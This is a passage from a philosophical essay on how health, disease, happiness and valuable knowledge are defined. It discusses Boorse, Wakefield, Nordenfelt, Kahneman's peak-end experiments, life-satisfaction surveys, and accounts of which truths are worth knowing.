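Kingma anticipates the reply that Boorse has simply described the concept of health, and that someone who used other reference classes would be talking about something else. Boorse had defended his choice of goals in a similar way, arguing that a builder who prefers wood to concrete makes a value judgment, but that this does not make "wood" an evaluative concept. Kingma accepts the comparison but questions what it achieves. She imagines a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it also sorts people by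 sexual orientation. Boorse accepts that homosexuality is a disease on his theory, because it interferes with reproduction, but he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. On the rival theory, homosexuality is healthy. Anyone who wants to know whether it is a disease must therefore first choose a theory, and biological facts alone do not determine which one to choose.

Boorse later replied that the rival concepts exist only in the minds of philosophers, whereas he is analysing a concept that medicine already has. Osteoporosis is an awkward case for this reply, because doctors did choose among reference classes for it. Boorse acknowledged the case and suggested that biologists may yet find that old age is not a proper stage of human life, which would make young adults the right comparison for everyone older. But as he noticed, this would make the menopause a disease. It would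 also not explain why doctors compare old men with young women.

The existing medical concept may also be indefinite. In a 2012 survey, Kari Tikkinen and colleagues asked Finnish lay people, doctors, nurses and members of parliament whether each of sixty conditions was a disease. Respondents broadly agreed about conditions such as breast cancer and pneumonia but disagreed a great deal about many of the others. *Current Dilemmas in Defining the Boundaries of Disease* (2017) argues that Boorse's theory gives doctors too little guidance about where to set the boundaries of chronic kidney disease, polycystic ovary syndrome and heart attacks.

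Kingma's argument seems right about contested cases, but it doesn't follow that every choice of reference class is a value judgment. Biologists might prefer the classes that best explain how bodies work, much as chemists prefer some ways of sorting substances to others. That choice wouldn't be moral or political. To defend his theory in this way, Boorse would have to show that explanation alone favours his classes. Doctors plainly had some other reason for judging old men's bones by young women's.

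How well a part functions also depends on its surroundings. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2014), who thinks Boorse is close to the truth, proposes measuring a part's efficiency in a benchmark environment. This would keep us from diagnosing lung disease in a climber gasping near the top of Everest. But we would also have to specify the benchmark environment before we could apply the theory.

### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction

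Jerome Wakefield (2014) agrees with Boorse that every medical disorder involves a dysfunction, meaning that some internal mechanism fails to perform its biological function. But he argues that a dysfunction is a disorder only if it also harms the person who has it, and that whether something is a harm is a question of value. He also disagrees with Boorse about functions, taking a mechanism's function to be what natural selection shaped it to do rather than what it typically contributes now.

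Wakefield's definition of disorder requires both harm and dysfunction. Poverty harms people, but a poor man's organs may all be working as they should, so poverty is not a disorder. Vitiligo, in which patches of skin lose their pigment, can be a dysfunction without harm. Boorse counts even a small patch as a disease, because the missing pigment would normally absorb ultraviolet light. If the patch is on the sole of a man's foot and never troubles him, Wakefield can say that something in the skin has failed but that the man has no disorder.

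Wakefield offered ten conditions that he considered harmless dysfunctions rather than disorders, and Boorse replied to them in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024). Part of their dispute is about whether a disease in one part of the body makes the whole organism diseased. Most people would call a pale patch on a man's skin a flaw in the skin without calling him unhealthy. But a pathologist who finds a small dead area in a liver will call it pathological before she knows whether it did any harm.

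Boorse also has a word for the conditions that matter to people, which narrows the disagreement. He calls someone *ill* when a disease is serious enough to be somewhat incapacitating, and he accepts that illness is relevant to who should get treatment. Wakefield's "disorder" falls somewhere between Boorse's "disease" and his "illness". Boorse and Wakefield still disagree about which of these a person must be free of to be healthy.

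Wakefield's definition is a hybrid of one factual and one evaluative condition. Walter Veit (2025) writes in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded in social justice alone* that philosophers of medicine have increasingly defended hybrids over the past decade, and that the opposition between purely biological and purely evaluative accounts has softened. Hybrids still face Kingma's problem. If the factual condition compares a patient with a reference class, someone must choose the class.

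### Nordenfelt's vital goals

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt starts from the whole person instead of her organs. In *On the Nature of Health* (1987), he holds that a person is healthy if she can reach her vital goals in standard circumstances. These are the states of affairs she needs for at least minimal happiness in the long run. They need not be the things she most wants. A man who wants only whisky may still have food, shelter and company among his vital goals.

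Two further conditions prevent the definition from counting healthy people as unhealthy. The definition concerns what a person can do in standard circumstances, so a flood that keeps a woman from the shops doesn't make her unhealthy. It also includes the ability to learn, so an immigrant who cannot earn a living because he does not yet speak the language is healthy if he could learn it.

Having defined health, Nordenfelt defines disease as a kind of bodily or mental process that tends to reduce its bearer's health. Someone can therefore have a disease and still be healthy, for instance while a tumour is too small to affect anything she does. Boorse illustrates his disagreement with Nordenfelt using two men who cannot lift a heavy weight. One has ordinary muscles, and the other is a naturally strong man weakened by Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little hormone.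 If the disease is stable and their lives are otherwise alike, Nordenfelt should call them equally healthy. Boorse says that only the first man is healthy, because the second man's adrenal glands are failing.

Nordenfelt's definition explains better than Boorse's why people care about health, since few people care about their adrenal glands except for what the glands allow them to do. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "minimal" happiness. Suppose a woman will be miserable unless she becomes a concert pianist, but her hands, though normal, are too small. We could call her unhealthy, which seems wrong, or we could say that minimal happiness doesn't include playing concerts. But someone has to make that judgment, and the woman may disagree. Nordenfelt accepts that his account needs such value judgments.

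### The World Health Organization's definition and its critics

The WHO's 1946 definition, in force since 1948, is stricter than any of these philosophers' definitions because it requires complete well-being. The American philosopher Daniel Callahan argued in 1973 that it turns every kind of human unhappiness into a medical problem. Machteld Huber and colleagues, writing in the *British Medical Journal* in 2011, objected that the word "complete" would leave most of us unhealthy most of the time. They proposed thinking of health as the ability to adapt and to manage one's own life in the face of physical, emotional and social challenges.

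Boorse had already criticised definitions based on adaptation. In 1947 the physician J. A. Ryle described a small, stocky coal miner whose build was partly due to childhood malnutrition, and suggested that he was probably better adapted to work underground than a tall, strong police recruit. Boorse points out that this does not show the miner to be free of disease, because the ways a body adapts to bad conditions can themselves be pathological. He adds that labour law would have a poor principle if it held that nothing is a disease if it helps you on the job.

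Boorse has a more basic objection to "positive" health, meaning health beyond the absence of disease. Everyone who removes diseases is working towards the same state, but improving on that state requires choosing a direction, because nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that her body allows. In his view, a doctor who recommends one of these goals has moved from medicine to advice about how to live. Boorse is still willing to use the term "positive health" for improvements that don't reduce other abilities, such as those from moderate exercise.

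Defenders of the WHO definition can say that it was meant to set an aim for governments, not to diagnose anyone. It also draws attention to how loneliness and poverty harm people's bodies. But we can take both seriously without building them into the definition of health if we use Boorse's distinction between being a disease and tending to cause one. If the woman with no disease and no friends is likely to fall ill because of her isolation, her isolation is bad for her health in the same way that smoking is. Keeping friendship out of the definition also lets researchers ask how much it contributes to health, which would be a strange question if having friends were part of what "healthy" means.

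### Infertility that nobody minds

For Boorse, a man of thirty who produces no sperm is a clear case of disease, even if he and his partner have never wanted children and the condition has no other effects. This is because reproduction is one of the two goals that define biological function. Boorse mentions that sterility would be a blessing to the parents of a large family in a world without contraception, but he still considers it a disease. A woman of sixty is also infertile, but she has no disease because infertility is typical for her age and sex.

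Boorse's definition seems to imply that a successful vasectomy gives a man a disease. Boorse can reply that "disease" is not a criticism and that the man is in excellent practical health. This reply will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks that calling a condition a disease gives a reason to do something about it.

On Wakefield's account, the thirty-year-old has a dysfunction, and whether he has a disorder depends on whether it harms him. If harm requires that someone suffer from the dysfunction or object to it, he is not harmed and so has no disorder. But if he fell in love again at forty and wanted a child, he would acquire a disorder without any change in his body. Wakefield could avoid this by saying that losing an important option harms even someone who does not want to use it, though it would then be hard to find a harmless case of infertility.

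Nordenfelt can give a more comfortable answer, because he separates the man's health from the classification of his condition. The man is healthy, since he doesn't need children to be minimally happy. His condition may still belong to a type that is a disease, because many people who have it do need children to be happy, or think they do. His health may decline at forty because his goals have changed, but his diagnosis will be the same. The WHO's definition doesn't help with this case, because it leaves disease undefined.

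### Ageing

Boorse compares people with others of the same age, so on his theory decline that is typical of seventy-five-year-olds cannot be a disease in a seventy-five-year-old. He adds a clause that counts any limitation caused by the environment as a disease, even if nearly everyone has it, which covers conditions such as lungs irritated by polluted air. The clause does not cover decline that comes from within the body, so his theory allows no universal genetic disease. Some medical authors list the normal failings of old age as diseases, which Boorse treats as an anomaly he cannot yet explain.

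Wakefield's definition can lead to the same conclusion for a different reason. It makes the diagnosis of the woman with the T-score of −2.6 depend on a fact about human evolution that no scan could reveal. If natural selection never shaped human bones to stay dense at seventy-five, no mechanism has failed in her, and she has no disorder, however much a broken hip would hurt her. If selection did shape them to stay dense that long, she has a disorder as soon as the thinning harms her.

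On Nordenfelt's definition, the woman is healthy now if she can still do what she needs to do to be reasonably happy, regardless of what is typical or what evolution favoured. If she breaks her hip and can no longer live in her own home, she may be less healthy, even if half the women her age are in the same position. This definition seems closer to what old people mean when they say their health is failing. On the WHO's definition, she was probably unhealthy long before the scan, as almost everyone is.

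Doctors have partly avoided having to decide whether she has a disease. Kanis argues that they should not choose whom to treat by T-score alone, because age affects the risk of fracture as much as bone density does and most fractures of this kind happen to people above the threshold. He recommends estimating each patient's probability of a fracture over the next ten years from her age, earlier fractures, smoking and several other factors, with or without a scan. The estimate doesn't depend on whether her bones count as normal for her age. Countries must decide separately how high the probability should be before she takes a drug, and Kanis expects them to choose different levels, depending partly on what they can afford.

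## Defining happiness

Researchers usually have to ask people how happy they are, whereas doctors can scan bones without asking patients how they feel. Researchers also have to decide what they mean by happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two senses of the word. In one sense, a happy life is one that goes well for the person living it, so calling someone happy is a value judgment. People who think well-being consists in getting what one wants might say that Genghis Khan had a happy life, while people who think evildoing impoverishes a life would disagree. In the other sense, happiness is a state of mind, much as depression is. Someone using the word this way could consistently say that only ignorant people are happy and pity them for it.

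Psychologists who study happiness usually mean a state of mind. Philosophers have three main proposals about which state it is, and researchers would need a different procedure to check for each.

### Pleasure, satisfaction and emotional condition

Hedonists about happiness say that a person is happy if her pleasant experiences outweigh her unpleasant ones. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely because of how the experiences feel, and pains as experiences that people find aversive for that reason alone. Researchers could check whether a woman was happy in March by having a device prompt her at random moments that month to rate her feelings. Hedonists about happiness need not share Sidgwick's view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

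Life satisfaction theorists say that a person is happy when she has a favourable attitude towards her life as a whole. The obvious way to check is to ask her how satisfied she is with it.

The American philosopher Daniel Haybron, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of being depressed or anxious. In *Happiness and pleasure* (2001), he argued that hedonism counts too much as happiness, because many pleasures seem to make no difference to how happy someone is. Eating a cracker is pleasant, but it would be odd to say it made a woman happier. Her moods and emotions do make a difference, and Haybron thinks her tendency to fall into them does too. A depressed man can be in a good mood for an afternoon and still be depressed, because he is liable to feel low again by evening.

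Haybron illustrates his view of happiness with a robot that guards a warehouse. When the robot finds an insect, it removes it and carries on. When it detects a burglar, it goes on high alert and treats every small noise as a threat. After several burglaries, it is easier to alarm for weeks. Small pleasures and pains are like the robot's response to insects, moods are like the state of alert, and a tendency to certain moods is like the increased sensitivity. To assess someone's emotional condition, researchers could borrow questions from anxiety and depression scales, such as whether she has found it difficult to relax. Several philosophers who are otherwise sympathetic to Haybron's view think that only moods and emotions should count, not tendencies to have them.

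The three definitions can disagree about the same person. A deeply distressed woman may keep so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, yet break down in tears when she has nothing to do. She may be happy by the hedonist's definition but not by Haybron's. A painter who wholeheartedly affirms her life despite being miserable is happy only by the life satisfaction theory. Psychologists often avoid choosing between the definitions by combining satisfaction and feelings under the name "subjective well-being". This covers most of what people mean by happiness, but a single score would hide that the painter is both satisfied and miserable.

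### Adding up the moments

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would register the height of a person's pleasure at every moment and trace it as a curve. Her happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the line for zero. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived the idea more than a century later. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, proposed calculating someone's happiness from a dense record of how good or bad each moment was. If u(t) is her rating at time t, then

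happiness between times a and b = ∫ u(t) dt, taken from a to b.

If she gives one rating a minute, this is the sum of her ratings. Kahneman called the result objective because a fixed rule combines the ratings, and anyone with the record can check the result. But it still depends on her feelings, since the ratings are reports of them.

In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) proved that anyone who accepts three conditions must rank episodes by adding up the ratings of their moments, possibly after rescaling those ratings. First, adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant must leave the total unchanged. Second, improving any moment must never make the total worse. Third, replacing one part of an episode with a part that is better overall must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

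The rescaling can change how two experiences compare. Two minutes of pain at 4 have the same raw total as one minute at 8. But if pain at 8 is really four times as bad as pain at 4, the single minute is twice as bad as the two milder ones. Adding the raw ratings requires the further assumption, roughly, that every step on the scale is the same size.

The intuition that repeated experiences of the same kind can be added up is strong. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give the example of a series of painful daily injections, where nine seem to differ from seven simply by the pain of two injections. Experiences of different kinds, such as a headache and a pang of guilt, are harder to add. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, admit that people may not be able to do this by untrained introspection. They suggest instead asking people whether they want the present moment to continue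 or to end, a question people can answer as easily about boredom and guilt as about pain.

Interrupting people at random moments all day is laborious, so Kahneman and several colleagues developed a substitute called the day reconstruction method. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. In a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, average enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 6 was 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone, and 2.15 when dealing only with their boss. The overall pattern of ratings resembled that in earlier studies that had asked people how they felt at the time.

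### How people remember pain

Kahneman's rule often conflicts with how people judge their own past experiences. Suppose a patient rates her pain once a minute during a medical procedure that could last three or four minutes.

| | Shorter procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain ratings | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
| Total | 15 | 19 |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 |
| Last moment | 8 | 4 |
| Average of worst and last | 8 | 6 |

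The longer procedure contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more, so it is worse on any rescaling that counts a 4 as painful. But Kahneman and his collaborators found that people's memories of such episodes follow the average of the worst and last moments, which they called the peak-end rule. If the patient's memory follows this rule, she will remember the longer procedure as less bad.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this with cold water in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In the short trial, participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the participants had the long trial first. The experimenters then told all the participants to expect a third trial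 and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Of the 32 participants in the main experiment, 22 chose the long trial. All 32 had recorded their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, and for 21 of them it had fallen by at least two points during the extra half-minute. Of these 21, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 whose pain had hardly changed. This difference is good evidence that the milder ending affected their choice. In a second group of 37, who did not have to record their pain, 65% also chose the long trial. Nobody described the last half-minute as pleasant, and most participants could say correctly how long each trial had lasted.

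Fredrickson and Kahneman found something similar with short films. They showed people sixteen plotless clips, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had one version lasting about 45 seconds and another lasting about two minutes. Viewers turned a knob to show how they felt as they watched, and later rated each clip as a whole. The average of the peak and final knob readings had a correlation of 0.77 with the later ratings for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Once the researchers accounted for this average, the length of the film made almost no difference to the later ratings.

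The medical evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. Patients in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every minute. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied a great deal, but the correlation between their length and the patients' later ratings was only 0.03. The average of peak and end discomfort had a correlation of 0.67 with those ratings.

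Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested the rule in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor finished the examination but left the tip of the instrument in place for about another minute, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. These patients later rated the whole procedure slightly less unpleasant than the other group did, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years.

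All these episodes were short, none mixed pleasure with pain, and the participants only had to endure or watch them. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged that the findings may not apply outside such cases. In a later review, Fredrickson called the evidence for the peak-end rule robust but qualified, and suggested that moments with personal meaning may dominate people's memories. This seems likely for a wedding or a year abroad, where the most important moment need not be the most intense or the last.

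The simpler rule of remembering the average rating would lead a patient to the same mistake as the peak-end rule, because the average in the example is 5 for the shorter procedure and 4.75 for the longer one. In 2022 Balca Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 results from studies of this kind. The peak and end predicted people's memories well, but no better than the average did, and duration had almost no effect. We can therefore be more confident that people neglect duration than that they attend to the peak and the end in particular. However, Dan Ariely found in *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998) that duration did affect people's memories of pain when the pain changed in intensity over time.

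### Which number is the misery

The patient's total of 19 and her peak-end average of 6 are in different units, but they lead to different conclusions about which procedure was worse. The total seems clearly the right measure of how much she suffered during the procedure. She would probably agree, because people who see a long and a short pattern of pain side by side almost always prefer the short one. The participants in the cold-water experiment seem to have made a mistake by their own standards rather than held an unusual view about pain.

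Kahneman and Riis describe the same mistake in a man who listens to a symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end. He says the horrible noise ruined the whole experience, but it ruined only his memory of the half hour of music he had already enjoyed.

Memory is still important, because people use it to make decisions. In a study of holidays by Derrick Wirtz and colleagues, people's wish to repeat a trip depended on how much they remembered enjoying it, not on how much they had enjoyed it at the time. Kahneman had once treated people's overall evaluations of their lives as flawed indications of objective happiness. He gave up this view in the paper with Riis, partly because people care deeply about the story of their lives. Kahneman and Riis say they have no general answer to what well-being is when experience and evaluation diverge. In a 2018 interview Kahneman went further and said he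 had helped develop tools to promote something he thought important but most people were not interested in.

The conflict matters for doctors. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong a procedure if doing so would make the patient's memory of it less bad. Prolonging it need not increase her total suffering, because remembering is also an experience. Suppose the extra minute adds 4 units of pain, but the milder memory spares her ten minutes of dread before her next appointment, at 1 unit per minute. She then suffers 6 units less overall. The longer procedure might also save her life if it makes her more willing to return for screening. A doctor could therefore accept that the total is the right measure of suffering and still prolong the procedure, preferably after asking the patient.

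A total is a more doubtful measure of happiness over many years. It does not depend on the order of the moments, but the philosophers Michael Slote and David Velleman have argued that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of good. Kahneman and Riis reply that the order of events obviously matters, because winning $1,000 is less exciting for someone who has just won a million. But once the ratings reflect this, they see no reason for the order of the ratings to matter. They imagine a woman of sixty whose thirties and forties differed greatly in happiness, and do not think we need to know which decade was happier to evaluate her life.

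Both sides may be right, because Slote and Velleman are discussing how good a life is, while the total is supposed to measure how happy someone was. The woman could be glad that her life improved without claiming that this gave her any more happiness in total.

Haybron would reject both numbers as measures of happiness, since a few minutes of pain may not change a patient's emotional condition. This seems to fit how we use the word "happy". We would not usually say that a cheerful woman was unhappy during a colonoscopy, although we would say that she was in pain.

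### Asking people how satisfied they are

Surveys of life satisfaction usually ask something like "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and offer a scale from 0 to 10. Answering takes less than half a minute, whereas reconstructing a day takes about forty minutes. People can also answer by their own standards, so a painter who cares about something else more than feeling good doesn't have to pretend otherwise.

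People's overall evaluations of their lives differ from their reports of daily feelings. Among the women in the Texas study, the correlation between the two was only 0.38. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but felt slightly better during the day. Income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction and only 0.05 with enjoyment. In a large global survey in 2010, income had a correlation of 0.44 with how people rated their lives and only 0.17 with positive feelings. Whether money makes people much happier therefore depends partly on which definition we choose.

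Comparing people's satisfaction scores assumes that they use the scale in roughly the same way. Suppose two women think their lives are going equally well by their own standards. One calls any life without serious illness satisfactory and answers 9, while the other expects more and answers 5. Haybron objects that being "satisfied" means thinking one's life is good enough, and that people's values often don't determine how good that is. A man with cancer may even become more satisfied than before his diagnosis because he now cares more about gratitude, though he believes his life has got worse. Asking people how well their lives are going instead of how satisfied they are could avoid part of this objection, but they would still have to combine very different goods and disappointments into one number.

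Differences like these can cancel out in large groups. Many bad thermometers could still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida, even if every reading were ten degrees too high. But the comparison fails if one state's thermometers overstate the temperature more than the other's, and comparisons between countries may have a similar problem.

Kahneman and Riis point out that the French report much lower life satisfaction than Americans. The gap is about as large as the one between employed and unemployed Americans, and it is hard to believe that French lives feel that much worse. The French also rate their health much lower than Americans do, although they live about three years longer. Across eighteen rich Western countries, average life satisfaction had a 0.85 correlation with self-reported health, but self-reported health had no correlation with life expectancy. The French may just answer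 questionnaires more negatively. This evidence is not conclusive, because life expectancy is only one sign of health, but it is a good reason to be cautious about national averages.

Researchers also assume that people have a settled attitude for the question to measure. Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack argued that people often make up an answer on the spot, and that good weather or finding a coin can change it. But in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day and found no reliable effect. Still, most people probably have not worked out how satisfied they are before someone asks.

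### Satisfaction as a kind of desire

Someone judging her life as a whole presumably compares it with how she wants it to go. If so, being satisfied with her life is close to having what Derek Parfit called her global desires fulfilled. These are desires about her whole life, or about a part of it considered as a whole. Parfit contrasted them with local desires, using the example of an addict who wakes every morning with a strong desire for a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If he always has a supply, he can fulfil this desire every day for the rest of his life. If we count every desire separately, the addiction makes his life go better. But when he considers his life as a whole, as he would in deciding how satisfied he is with it, he would rather not be an addict.

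Satisfaction seems to differ importantly from the fulfilment of desire, since a person can think she has what she wants when she does not. Hooker imagines an amateur detective who spends five years on the case of a missing child and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved it. She was satisfied, but her desire to solve the case was not fulfilled. Chris Heathwood thinks the desires that matter for well-being are those a person believes she has fulfilled, so on his view the detective did well. L. W. Sumner thinks a person's satisfaction counts towards her well-being only if she would still be satisfied after learning the relevant facts, so on his view she did not.

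The two theories can be made to agree as accounts of well-being, but Sumner's condition seems out of place in an account of happiness as a state of mind. A friend who knew about the detective's mistake might think that her life had gone badly, but he would have no reason to deny that she was satisfied.

Life satisfaction, like a global desire, requires thinking about one's life as a whole. Dogs and babies cannot do this, but they seem able to be happy. A life satisfaction theorist could say that we use the word "happy" differently for them. It seems more natural to say that they are happy in one of the ways that adults are, which favours a definition based on feelings or moods.

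### Whether a contented but immoral person is happy

All three definitions leave out whether someone is a good person or leads a worthwhile life. Experimental philosophers have tested whether ordinary speakers do the same. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness* (2011), Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe described a woman called Maria who feels good almost all the time, either as a mother devoted to her children or as someone chasing a celebrity lifestyle in Los Angeles. People were more willing to call the mother happy. When Maria felt bad instead, her way of life made little difference to whether people called her unhappy.

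Phillips, Knobe and other colleagues followed this with *True Happiness* (2017), which reported five studies focused on morality. Participants were less willing to call someone happy if the person was immoral, even when the story described the same good feelings and satisfaction. Academics, including some who study happiness, showed the same effect. The researchers found that doubt about whether an immoral person could really feel so good did not explain the participants' answers.

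Markus Kneer and Haybron came to a different conclusion in *Happiness and Well-Being: Is It All in Your Head?*, where they varied a person's outward circumstances separately from her state of mind. The circumstances made no difference to about two thirds of participants' judgments of whether she was "happy", though they mattered more to judgments of whether she had a "good life". In separate experiments, Kneer and Haybron described people who took part in wrongdoing that their society accepted. Most participants thought these people did not have good lives, but the people's bad character did not affect how happy participants thought they were.

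These results are hard to reconcile completely. People may think differently about someone who does wrong alone than about someone who does wrong along with everyone around him. English speakers may also use "happy" in both of the encyclopedia's senses, depending on the story. The evidence from Kneer and Haybron suggests that the psychological sense is more common, and Haybron's own theory depends on this.

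Even if Phillips and Knobe are right about ordinary speakers, psychologists can still define happiness without mentioning morality. They can define it as pleasant feelings, in which case a contented murderer's feelings count like anyone else's. But they can't assume that people who answer the question "How happy are you?" are using the same definition. Some may be reporting a mood and others appraising their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends asking directly about satisfaction, feelings or whatever else the researchers want to measure.

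A definition of happiness that leaves out morality may still require a decision about where to draw the line, as with bone density. Hedonists have traditionally said that a person is happy if she has more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. Some psychologists have suggested that people need about three times as many pleasant feelings as unpleasant ones to flourish, though the evidence for any particular ratio is weak. Most people report more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones, so they are happy by the traditional standard, but many of them might not be if the line were at three to one.

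## Defining knowledge, truth and wisdom

Truth has the best claim to be objective of anything on Frankena's list. A woman who says she is happy is hard to contradict, but if she says her flight leaves at six, the timetable may show that she is wrong. Aristotle's definition is still a good start. A person speaks truly when she says of what is that it is, or of what is not that it is not. Someone who says that stars form from collapsing clouds of hydrogen speaks truly if they do form that way, whatever anyone believes or hopes.

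Frankena placed the good in knowing or believing a truth, but "have true beliefs" does not tell anyone which truths to look for.

### Which truths are worth having

Suppose Ben spends a month memorising 1,000 phone numbers, while Ana spends it learning ten facts about tuberculosis, including what causes it, how it spreads and why patients have to take several drugs at once. If we count true beliefs, Ben has done better by 100 to 1. Yet hardly anyone would say he used his month better, even if neither of them ever makes a phone call or meets a patient. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that inquirers want something besides truth. *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) quotes William Alston as saying that if truth were all we wanted, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories.

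Treanor thinks this argument depends on a bad way of counting. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only that he has a daughter, although each could state their knowledge in one sentence. The word "and" makes the extra content obvious, but other sentences contain just as much without it. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" combines two claims, that Socrates was once alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs it takes to empty the bottle. Ana's ten facts may contain more truth than Ben's 1,000, so she may have done better even if truth is all that matters.

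This is a good objection to counting sentences, but it probably doesn't remove the problem. If each phone number contains some fixed amount of truth, however small, a long enough directory will contain more truth than Ana's ten facts. Anyone who would still prefer to understand tuberculosis must care about something other than the amount of truth. Treanor also gives no way to measure how much truth a sentence contains, so we can't check whether Ana's facts contain more than a given directory.

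Another reply is that Ben's phone numbers are worth knowing, but only slightly. People are naturally curious and want the truth for its own sake. Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch infer that any true belief is worth having to some extent, although people with limited time usually have better things to do than collect trivial ones. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, finds this hard to believe. Suppose there are 53 motes of dust on a library desk. A reader with nothing else to do still seems to have no reason to count them. Even if he were immortal and had unlimited time, counting them would be no more attractive.

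Grimm compares wanting the truth for its own sake to wanting to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake. Someone who wants to read *Don Quixote* because she values reading things that are funny and moving need not see any value in reading the fine print of a Sears catalogue. Similarly, Grimm suggests that our purely intellectual curiosity is about questions of the form "Why this rather than that?", such as why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. He thinks much of our everyday curiosity, such as wondering what a stranger in a café is reading, comes from practical concerns instead.

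But we can ask a question of this form about any fact, such as why there are 53 motes of dust and not 54, or why the first number on page 12 of the phone book ends in a 7. Grimm welcomes the endless supply of such questions because it explains why curiosity seems to have no limit, but many of them are dull. He can't exclude the dull ones just by pointing out that nobody asks them, because he says the question about the tides is worth answering even for people who are too overworked or ill to be curious about it.

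The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher doubts that worthwhile truths share any feature independent of people's interests. In *Unacceptable Images*, he recounts how American physicists failed to persuade politicians to pay for the superconducting supercollider, a machine for finding the Higgs boson. Defenders of such projects say that understanding what matter is made of is worthwhile for its own sake. Kitcher agrees that science aims at significant truths rather than "any old truth", but thinks their significance depends on what people care about. Public money for physics could also pay for other research, so someone has to judge which questions matter more.

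Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, illustrates this view with syphilis. Before researchers found the bacterium that causes it, they studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might be a clue to the cause. After the discovery, this question stopped being significant, though the answers were as true as before. It had mattered because people wanted to know the cause of syphilis, and they wanted to know the cause in order to be healthy. Like Hume's chain of wants, a chain of significance has to end somewhere, and for Kitcher it ends in a practical aim or in curiosity. A child who looks up at a fossil Tyrannosaurus wants to know what dinosaurs were like and doesn't need a further reason.

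Kitcher can easily explain why the phone book isn't worth memorising. But his view also implies that a question can lose its significance because people get bored with it. Jeremy Simon objects that a project could then stop being science because interests changed in some distant part of the community. Magnus replies that Simon has mistaken an account of what science aims at for a test of what counts as science. This seems right, but Magnus also thinks Kitcher relies heavily on natural curiosity without analysing it much.

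In lectures at Oxford, Thomas Hurka (2024) defended an account of significance that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. He thinks that knowing the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island is good in itself, but has very little value. Knowledge is worth more, in his view, when it is more general, in either of two ways. A truth can cover more of the world, as a law about all moving bodies covers more than a fact about one lawn. A truth can also explain more of the other things a person knows. Even biologists who study a single pond, for example, may be able to explain how the temperature of the water affects one species after another.

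Hurka illustrates the value of explanation with a deliberately simple scoring rule. Each truth a person knows gets 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other truth she has used it to explain. Seven unconnected truths score 7. If one explains the other six, it gets 7 units and the others get 1 each, for a total of 13. If one explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the total is 17. The top truth gets 7 units because it helps to explain all six below it, the two in the middle get 3 each, and the four at the bottom get 1 each.

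This rule explains why it is better for Ana to understand tuberculosis than to know ten unrelated facts, but it doesn't give her a higher score than Ben. Ten truths can score at most 55 (10 + 9 + … + 1), when each explains all those after it. Ben's 1,000 phone numbers score 1,000. Hurka therefore also needs his assumption that truths come in kinds and that further truths of the same kind quickly become worth very little. If Ben's first phone number were worth 1 unit and each later one were worth half as much as the one before, all 1,000 would be worth less than 2.

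Someone still has to decide that two phone numbers are truths of the same kind, but that the cause of tuberculosis and its treatment are truths of different kinds. Hurka admits that these kinds don't come from nature, and that how we divide them reflects a judgment about which knowledge is better. His account doesn't rely on people's interests, but it still needs a value judgment to get the right answer about the phone book.

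Hurka's rule also applies regardless of what the knowledge is about. If someone understood the popular music of the 1960s as thoroughly as Ana understands tuberculosis, their knowledge would be equally good in itself. This is easier to accept given that Ana's knowledge might also save a life.

### Scoring accuracy

We can measure accuracy much more exactly than significance. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a penalty for weather forecasts that still has many uses. A forecaster states the probability q that something will happen. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't.

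Suppose she is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow. By her own lights, the penalty she should expect from reporting q is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

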